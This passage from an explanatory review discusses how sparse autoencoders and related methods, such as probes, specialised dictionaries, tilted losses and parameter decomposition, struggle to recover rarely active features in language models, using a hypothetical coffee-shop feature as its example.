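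TopK still found nearly all the directions, so the data contained enough information to identify them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The other designs found directions that rebuilt the activations fairly well but didn't match the true features. The same problem may partly explain their results with unequal frequencies. But BatchTopK recovered 0.1 per cent of features when all were equally frequent and at least 7 per cent when some were much more frequent than the rest, which suggests that high frequency does help a feature get a latent.

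TopK's advantage did not carry over to activations from Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones, whose directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. For a typical feature, there was practically no chance that any restricted latent could reach its direction. But the restricted latents were almost as easy to interpret as the ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.90, and edits based on them worked about as well. The restricted version of TopK also performed about as well as the ordinary version. Good scores on a real model are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's features, especially the rare ones.

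The course of training supports the same conclusion. One autoencoder explained 80 per cent of the variance after 5 per cent of its training, compared with 86 per cent at the end, and by then most of its directions had hardly moved from their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesise that such autoencoders combine nearly random directions efficiently instead of finding new ones. If so, rare features would be especially hard to find, since the activations do little to move a latent towards them.

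### More features than latents

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses synthetic data that is larger and more like language. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Feature frequencies follow a power law from 0.4 down to 0.0005. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. Features under the same parent cannot be active together, just as a single animal cannot be both a dog and a bird.

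The recommended autoencoders have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because autoencoders for language models are also thought to have too few latents. They train on 200 million samples, so even the rarest feature fires about 100,000 times, which by the estimate above is far more than an autoencoder needs to learn a direction. If an autoencoder leaves out the rarest features in this benchmark, a lack of examples is not a plausible reason.

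A follow-up, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), assumes that autoencoders of this size learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features and classifies the other 12,288 as outside the dictionary. This pattern fits the explanation based on value, in which latents go to the features that reduce the error most. The rarest features are also slightly weaker, with an average strength of 4 when active, compared with 5 for the most common. That difference alone would reduce the value of a latent by about a third, whereas the difference in frequency reduces it by a factor of 800.

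Even the latents that matched a feature detected it imperfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if a latent fires on most occurrences of its feature and on little else. The best design averaged about 0.88, while supervised linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because each had a threshold tuned to its feature, whereas any value above zero counted as a latent firing. But the probes show that a linear readout could detect these features accurately despite interference.

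Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute part of the problem to mixing, where minimising squared error encourages an autoencoder with too few latents to blend several features into one latent. If the feature for a coffee shop has no latent of its own, it could therefore distort the latent for the shop's neighbourhood rather than just being absent from the dictionary. Allowing more latents to be active made them detect more true occurrences of their features but also fire more often by mistake.

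Tests disagree on how well Matryoshka autoencoders recover the true features. In the tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Matryoshka matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU were close to each other. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark and found that Matryoshka had the worst match. They measured the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its most similar latent, which would be roughly 0.15 for random directions. TopK scored 0.64 with 20 active latents and 0.83 with 100, while Matryoshka scored 0.31 and 0.38.

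The two groups used different training settings and measures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso paired each latent with a different feature and left unpaired features out of the average, so a design could do well on their measure by learning a quarter of the features accurately. So it is too early to say which design is best for rare features. Neither group reports recovery for features as rare as the neighbourhood feature, since even the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench is 500 times as common.

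Another design, Matching Pursuit, chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. This is closer to the joint readouts described earlier, except that the autoencoder also has to learn the directions. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction in SynthSAEBench but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso narrowed the layer, its reconstruction improved but its match to the features got worse. They concluded that it was using accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error.

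### Why sparse data can still help

Autoencoders miss rarely active features, even though theory suggests that sparsity makes features easier to identify. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an autoencoder can exactly recover every feature when the features are extremely sparse, but generally fails to do so otherwise. The proof covers a simple autoencoder with no sparsity penalty, at least as many latents as features, and the same weights in the encoder and decoder.

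Less sparse features interfere with one another, like the three directions in a plane described earlier. There, true values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give readings of 0.3, 0 and 0, even though the latents have the right directions. These errors disappear as the chance that any feature is active approaches zero. Cui and colleagues also prove that, in this limit, the true directions are the only best solution if there are as many latents as features.

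The theorem's assumptions leave out most of what makes rare features hard to find. It assumes that every feature has the same frequency and that the autoencoder minimises the expected loss, which amounts to having unlimited data. It also assumes that no two directions have a positive overlap. At most $2d$ directions can meet that condition in $d$ dimensions, so a layer as wide as Gemma's could hold only 4,608 features. The recovery theorem of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg allows unequal prevalence, and in that setting an autoencoder recovers the most prevalent features first as it grows.

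The apparent contradiction comes from the two meanings of sparsity. Making all features less frequent simplifies the data, but making one feature rarer than the others only reduces the number of times it appears. In the averaging estimate, a feature has $n=Np$ examples in a run of $N$ tokens, so the squared error in its direction, relative to its squared length, is about

$$\frac{k}{Np}$$

If every feature becomes ten times less frequent, both $k$ and $p$ fall by a factor of ten and the error stays the same. The examples also become easier to sort. When an average of one feature is active per token, 58 per cent of the tokens with any active feature have exactly one, and their activations point in that feature's direction. But if only the coffee shop feature becomes ten times less frequent, $k$ stays almost the same and the error grows tenfold.

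Two small experiments in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) show both effects. In the first, a toy network had 20 features and 20 dimensions, so each feature could have its own dimension. When each feature was inactive 99 per cent of the time, 82 per cent of the features still appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, none did. Sparse features were no harder to store, but they took longer to learn because each appeared in few batches. This experiment tested the network that stores the features, but an autoencoder's latents also get few useful updates when a feature seldom appears.

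In the second experiment, Bal trained autoencoders on a toy network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions, with fewer than two features active on average. TopK autoencoders recovered 11 per cent of the feature directions when they could use 13 latents at once, and all of them when they could use only four. Reconstruction error was 34 times higher with the limit of four. When the data are sparse, a strict limit on active latents can therefore lead an autoencoder to the true features despite a higher reconstruction error.

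Bal also found that a latent can match a feature's direction without being a useful detector of that feature. In this well-trained autoencoder, two of the 22 matching latents never fired when their features were active. The usual measure ignores a direction's sign, so when two features point in opposite directions, one latent can count as a match for both but fire for only one. SynthSAEBench's measure of matching directions also ignores sign, but its F1 score would reveal such a latent.

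### Rarely firing latents

Many of an autoencoder's least active latents do not correspond to any rare feature, even though a rare feature should have a latent that seldom fires. When Nanda trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on a one-layer language model, about 60 per cent of the latents (almost 10,000) fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these were detecting the same thing. In 97.5 per cent of them, the encoder direction had a cosine above 0.95 with the group's average, and one input activated 95 per cent of the group.

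The latents shared an encoder direction, but their decoder directions were all different, and Nanda could not find a meaning for the shared direction. Removing the group lowered reconstruction performance only from 92 to 91 per cent by his measure. An autoencoder trained from a different random start found almost the same encoder direction, so he suspected that it reflected something real about the model. When he prevented the latents from using that direction, they came to share another.

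A commenter suggested that these latents were dying. If a latent is not useful, the sparsity penalty pushes it to fire less, and the direction that best avoids firing may be the same for every such latent. But the encoder changes only when the latent fires, so the process slows down as the latent becomes rarer. If so, a frequency of one in a million depends more on how long training has lasted than on the text. Nanda found the argument persuasive, but nobody in the discussion tested it directly.

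The size of this group of latents also depends on the model and the training method. A second autoencoder, trained on a two-layer model, had few such latents and more that never fired. By April 2024, Anthropic reported that its revised training method left fewer than 1 per cent of latents dead.

Even when a rarely firing latent has a clear meaning, the model may not have learned the corresponding feature. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on versions of those models with random weights. In many cases, latents from the random models were about as easy to interpret as latents from the trained ones. The latents from the random models tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens. A latent that fires only on an unusual word would rarely fire and be easy to describe, but it could also come from an untrained network.

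If a latent represents the coffee shop, it should also fire when a text describes the shop without naming it. Finding the same latent after retraining from a different random start would be weaker evidence, because Nanda's shared direction also reappeared when training was repeated that way.

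## What the unrecovered remainder contains, and other ways to reach it

Rarely firing latents are poor evidence that a model has rare features, so the argument that many features remain undiscovered is based mainly on what models know. Chris Olah made this argument in a July 2024 Anthropic update.

### The dark-matter argument

Claude had learned about San Francisco's coffee shops and street intersections, but the dictionary of 13 million features included only some of the city's neighbourhoods. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, and concluded that there should be at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. That would be at least 1.3 billion. He made the same argument about people, since Claude had learned who he was but his team was a long way from finding a "Chris Olah" feature. He also suggested that models may have features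 for memorised text, which could be numerous and extremely sparse.

Olah called these features the dark matter of neural networks, after the matter that astronomers know only through its influence. They might be the vast majority of a model's features, though he thought them less important because they are rare. Features below some frequency may be impossible to find unless someone develops a far more efficient way to learn dictionaries.

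The argument assumes that a model has a separate feature for everything it has information about. Smith disputes this assumption, and Olah does not defend it. The argument also assumes that the hundred-to-one ratio holds for other subjects as well as San Francisco.

A large model could hold all 1.3 billion features, though a small one could not. If each feature were the AND of two others, they would take up about 25 billion parameters, at the earlier estimate of 39 bits per feature and 2 bits per parameter.

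### What missing features would add to the error

Olah proposed studying the missing features indirectly, and an obvious place to look is the SAE error, the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) calls this error "dark matter". The error is different from the set of missing features, because a missing feature that almost never fires adds almost nothing to the average error, and an autoencoder can make large errors without missing any features.

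If 1.3 billion equally strong features have frequencies inversely proportional to rank, those ranked after the 13 millionth contribute about a fifth of the activations' average squared length. If frequency falls with the square of rank, they contribute less than a ten-millionth. We therefore can't infer how many rare features are missing from the size of the error unless we already know how their frequencies are distributed.

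Engels and colleagues looked at the structure of the error as well as its size. They model it as a sum of three parts:

$$h-\hat h=\text{missing features}+\text{dense part}+\text{errors in learned features}$$

The dense part of the remainder is anything in the activations that is not a sum of a few directions, such as noise. In one study, researchers used about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to fit a linear map that predicts an autoencoder's error vector from the original activation. The map explained about half of the error's variance, ranging from 15 to 72 per cent across autoencoders. A separate linear probe explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length.

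This is surprising at first, because an autoencoder is nonlinear and its errors could have been irregular. Missing features would explain it if they occupied dimensions that the learned features hardly use, because a linear map could then pick out those dimensions and predict the missing part exactly.

The prediction is different if the missing features are spread evenly over the same dimensions as the learned ones. Suppose they contribute a share $s$ of the squared length. The best linear map then simply returns the fraction $s$ of the whole activation, which gives

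$$R^2=s,\qquad \text{share of the activation still unexplained}=s(1-s)$$

If missing features made up a fifth of the activation, R² would be only 0.2. The unexplained share follows a parabola that peaks when half the activation is missing. Engels and colleagues expected a straight line but found such a curve when they simulated activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. They concluded that the method works less well on random directions. It worked on activations they built from a real autoencoder's directions, where its estimates of two kinds of added noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90.

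The R² of about a half suggests that much of the error lies in dimensions that the autoencoder neglects. Rare features might be there, as in Liu and colleagues' picture of poorly separated features squeezed into a small region. But the same R² could come from a few features that are active on almost every token and that a sparse dictionary handles badly. The sample is also too small to reliably include very rare features. At the frequencies assumed earlier, 247,000 tokens would contain an average of 0.25 mentions of the neighbourhood and 0.0025 mentions of the coffee shop.

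The predictable length of the error also has more than one explanation. If the missing features are perpendicular and either on or off, the squared length of their sum is a weighted sum of their values, so a linear probe can predict it. But the probe would also succeed if common features marked the kinds of text that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, whatever the error consists of.

### Wider dictionaries and better encoders

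As autoencoders get wider, they should learn more of the missing features and leave less error. If feature frequencies were inversely proportional to rank, each tenfold increase in latents would capture another 11 per cent of the squared length. Engels and colleagues found that the linearly predictable part of the error shrank with width. But the rest stayed roughly constant in Gemma's middle layers when the average number of active latents was held fixed, and it fell somewhat in the other layers. Larger autoencoders also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

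They infer that the constant part probably does not consist of features that have yet to be learned. To support this, they trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on the linearly predictable part left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the other, and its latents were about 5 percentage points easier to interpret. Both differences are small. The new autoencoders also trained on about 100 million tokens, in which the coffee shop feature would fire about once, so they could only have found missing features that are much more common. Features too rare for any dictionary in the study to learn would add the same error at every width, so they would look like part of the constant part.

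Engels and colleagues kept the learned directions but replaced the one-step encoder with a more powerful one that chose the active latents by iterative search. This reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 per cent and left the part that was not linearly predictable almost unchanged. So if the dictionary's directions are right, interference in the one-step encoder is not the main source of that part.

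Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. Restoring either one reversed some of the increase in log-loss caused by using the autoencoder's reconstruction, roughly in proportion to that part's size. But these results are averages over ordinary text, so they mostly reflect common features.

### Known features in board games

Researchers don't have to guess what the error contains if they test autoencoders in a setting with known features. Engels and colleagues cite *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen et al., 2024), which used board games to measure what proportion of the true features autoencoders learn. The moves of a game determine the position, so researchers know what a model that follows the game should represent, such as which piece is on each square.

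Researchers can also use known features to tell poor storage from a poor dictionary. If a linear probe reads a property accurately but no latent detects it, storage noise can't explain why the autoencoder missed it. Extreme rarity can't explain it either if the property is common, and many combinations of piece and square occur in a large share of games. The autoencoder might instead have split the property among several latents or merged it with others. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, linear probes detected even the most frequent features more accurately than latents did. So if an autoencoder doesn't find a coffee shop feature, that is weak evidence that the feature was too rare to recover.

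### Probes for a named feature

A probe can reach a rare feature because its training text can contain the feature more often than ordinary text does. Someone who knows the coffee shop's name can search for texts that mention it, or write some. By the averaging estimate used earlier for autoencoders, 180 examples, each with 20 other active features, would give a direction with a cosine of 0.95 to the true one. The shop's rarity on the web only makes those examples harder to collect.

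Collecting them can be difficult when a search for the name isn't enough. To measure how reliably latents detect their concepts, researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each for relevant passages. This yielded too little data for the Golden Gate Bridge, which is presumably mentioned far more often than any coffee shop. The sample contained about 20 million tokens, in which the coffee shop feature would fire 0.2 times on average.

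Rarity also makes the probe harder to test. The coffee shop probe is useful for scanning ordinary text only if false alarms are rarer than one token in a hundred million. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a researcher would have to run the probe on about 300 million tokens of unrelated text without a false alarm. That text should include mentions of other cafés with the same name, to check that the probe detects the shop and not just its name.

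A probe that passes this test still answers only part of the question. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation, and place a successful probe near the bottom. A probe for the shop could also work by adding up general features that the model combines. And researchers need to know about the shop before they can train a probe for it, so they can't use probes to count the features that remain unknown.

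### Autoencoders for one subject

A researcher who can name the subject but not the individual features can train an autoencoder on text about that subject. Suppose text about San Francisco makes up one in 100,000 tokens on the web and includes every mention of the coffee shop. Within that text, the shop's feature fires on one token in a thousand. Fourteen million such tokens contain 14,000 examples, whereas 14 million random tokens contain 0.14. A latent for the shop also reduces the average training loss 100,000 times as much as it would on random text. The main limit is supply, because finding those 14 million tokens would require searching 1.4 trillion tokens of ordinary text.

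Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested this approach in *Decoding Dark Matter*. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens from scientific papers to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a general web collection, then continued training an existing autoencoder for Gemma on the retrieved text. At a given number of active latents, this specialised autoencoder preserved the model's predictions on physics text better than one trained further on the whole collection. Its latents also promoted more of the rare tokens in physics papers. This is indirect evidence about rare concepts, since a latent can raise the probability of a rare word without detecting what the word refers to.

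Retrieving text by meaning worked better than retrieving it by keywords, which did especially badly on physics text in a different format. Training repeatedly on the seed text improved results on similar text but made them worse on other formats. An unrepresentative seed could therefore leave out the features the researcher wanted.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried a practical task. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so that it learned to rely on gender. They then removed latents connected with gender and measured accuracy on a balanced test set. Their specialised autoencoders used 8 million tokens retrieved with just five biographies as the seed. The table gives the accuracy for the worst of the four groups, such as male nurses:

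| Autoencoders | After removing latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to one eighth of the latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to one eighth of the latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The original classifier scored 24.4 per cent, and one trained on balanced data scored 91.9 per cent. Specialisation helped a great deal when the dictionary was small, but with full-sized dictionaries and retraining the advantage was only half a percentage point. Muhamed and colleagues also chose which latents to remove using labelled, balanced data, which a user of the method might not have. Gender is a common feature, so the experiment is stronger evidence that training on a narrow subject helps than that it recovers rare features.

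### Changing the weights in the objective

Even within one subject, an average loss favours the subject's common features. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried a tilted loss, which puts more weight on the worst errors. If $L_i$ is the loss on token $i$ in a batch of $N$ tokens, the tilted loss is

$$\frac1t\ln\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\right)$$

This approaches the ordinary average as $t$ nears zero, and the largest loss in the batch as $t$ grows. During training, each token's weight is proportional to $e^{tL_i}$. In a batch of 4,096 tokens where one has a loss of 2 and the rest have a loss of 1, a tilt of 10 gives that token 84 per cent of the total weight.

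In a million-parameter model trained on children's stories, an autoencoder with a very large tilt had smaller errors on rare tokens but a slightly higher average error. For Gemma, larger tilts led to latents for more of the rare physics tokens, and descriptions of the latents were better at predicting when they would fire. Many of the latents also fired more broadly. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as detecting rare concepts better but losing fine control. For example, a broad latent might detect an unusual passage about a coffee shop without distinguishing that shop from others.

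The tilted loss gives more weight to tokens with large errors, which don't always contain rare features. If the coffee shop is one of 20 equally strong features active on a token, leaving it out increases the squared error by only about a twentieth of the activation's squared length. Other tokens may have much larger errors for unrelated reasons. Reweighting also can't help with a feature that is absent from the batch, and in ordinary text the coffee shop feature would appear in only about one in 24,000 batches of 4,096 tokens. A tilted loss doesn't require a list of features, but someone still has to choose text on the right subject to include enough examples of the shop in training.

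Cui and colleagues propose a different reweighting, which gives less weight to dimensions that more features share. It is meant to correct a problem with reconstruction error itself, which can be zero even when the recovered feature values are wrong. For example, if the two features in an antipodal pair have values of 1.0 and 0.8, an autoencoder with the right directions recovers values of 0.2 and 0 but still reconstructs the activation perfectly.

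This reweighting doesn't depend on how rare a feature is. If rare features share dimensions more often than common ones do, it could even make them harder to find, because it would reduce the weight of the dimensions that hold them.

### Taking the weights apart

All these methods start from activations, so they find a feature only if it is active in the text they use. A model's weights contain whatever it has learned about the coffee shop, even if nobody has run the model on text about the shop. Parameter decomposition methods try to split those weights into separate mechanisms.

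Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes another. There can be more of these subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For each input $x$, a small network estimates how important subcomponent $c$ is, as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training then replaces the weight matrix with

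$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top},\qquad g_c(x)\le m_c\le 1$$

where $v_c$ is the direction that the subcomponent reads, $u_c$ is the one that it writes, and each $m_c$ is a random number in the permitted range. Training requires the model's output to stay nearly the same while making the importance values as small as possible. A subcomponent with an importance of zero must therefore be removable by any amount without affecting the output. The method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models.

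Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They added a search for the removals that damage the output most, because random removals can miss harmful combinations. They report that the subcomponents were about as interpretable as the latents of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a layer's computation, and that single mechanisms were less often split into several pieces. They also used the decomposition to edit the model's weights and change how it predicts emoticons.

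Parameter decomposition has one advantage for rare features. The subcomponents have to add up to the original matrix, and the penalty for any discrepancy doesn't depend on how often the model uses the weights involved. The weights that hold the coffee shop's address therefore can't simply drop out of the sum the way the shop's feature can drop out of an autoencoder's reconstruction.

But that requirement doesn't separate the address from everything else. The losses that separate mechanisms are averages over text, so a mechanism needed on one token in a hundred million barely affects them. It could stay mixed with a more common mechanism or end up in the small remainder that Braun and colleagues allow. The training text would still need to mention the shop often enough for the method to isolate it, even though nobody has to name the shop or choose San Francisco as a subject in advance. A model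 of this size is also a poor place to look for the rarest features, because at about 20 parameters for each AND of two features, it can hold at most 3.4 million such ANDs.

### Interference between weights

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that reading a model's mechanisms from its weights would be difficult even if a researcher had found every feature correctly. Multiplying the matrices between two features gives a single number, called a virtual weight, that describes how one affects the other. If features share dimensions, their overlaps affect these numbers. With three directions in a plane, the virtual weight from French to the neighbourhood is −½, even though the network has learned no connection between them.

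Olah and colleagues call such unwanted connections interference weights. They trained two toy networks with different random starts, each storing 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated toy model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so removing the small ones would not have separated them. A more principled test is to remove one weight at a time and check whether the loss rises, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. With 1.3 billion features, there would be more than $10^{18}$ weights to test.

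Interference weights also occur in a trained language model. In Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson expanded a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the output was for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight changed a prediction, it made it worse.

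The researchers measured each weight's effectiveness by estimating the average divergence between the model's predictions with and without it. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the weights raised the log-loss by only about 0.01 nats. That still left tens of millions of helpful weights, far more than the number of parameters in the original model. The most helpful 2.4 per cent of weights accounted for an estimated 90 per cent of the total benefit, but reaching 99 per cent took nearly 14 per cent of them. The researchers suspect that a better choice of features would give a sparser result. They also expect decompositions of parameters to show similar interference.

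Effectiveness is an average over text, so filtering by it again disadvantages rare features. The cut-off for removing 70 per cent of the weights was about $1.3\times10^{-10}$ nats. If a larger model had the same cut-off, the filter would remove a weight that changed the predictions by 0.01 nats on every coffee shop token, because its effectiveness would be only $10^{-10}$ nats. It would keep a weight with the same effect on every neighbourhood token, whose effectiveness would be $10^{-8}$ nats.

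Such a small average is also hard to measure. The Transformer Circuits Thread study used about 537 million tokens to estimate effectiveness, and a sample of that size would include only roughly five tokens about the coffee shop. Measuring the weight's effect on text about the shop would solve both problems, but the researcher would first have to know which shop to look for.
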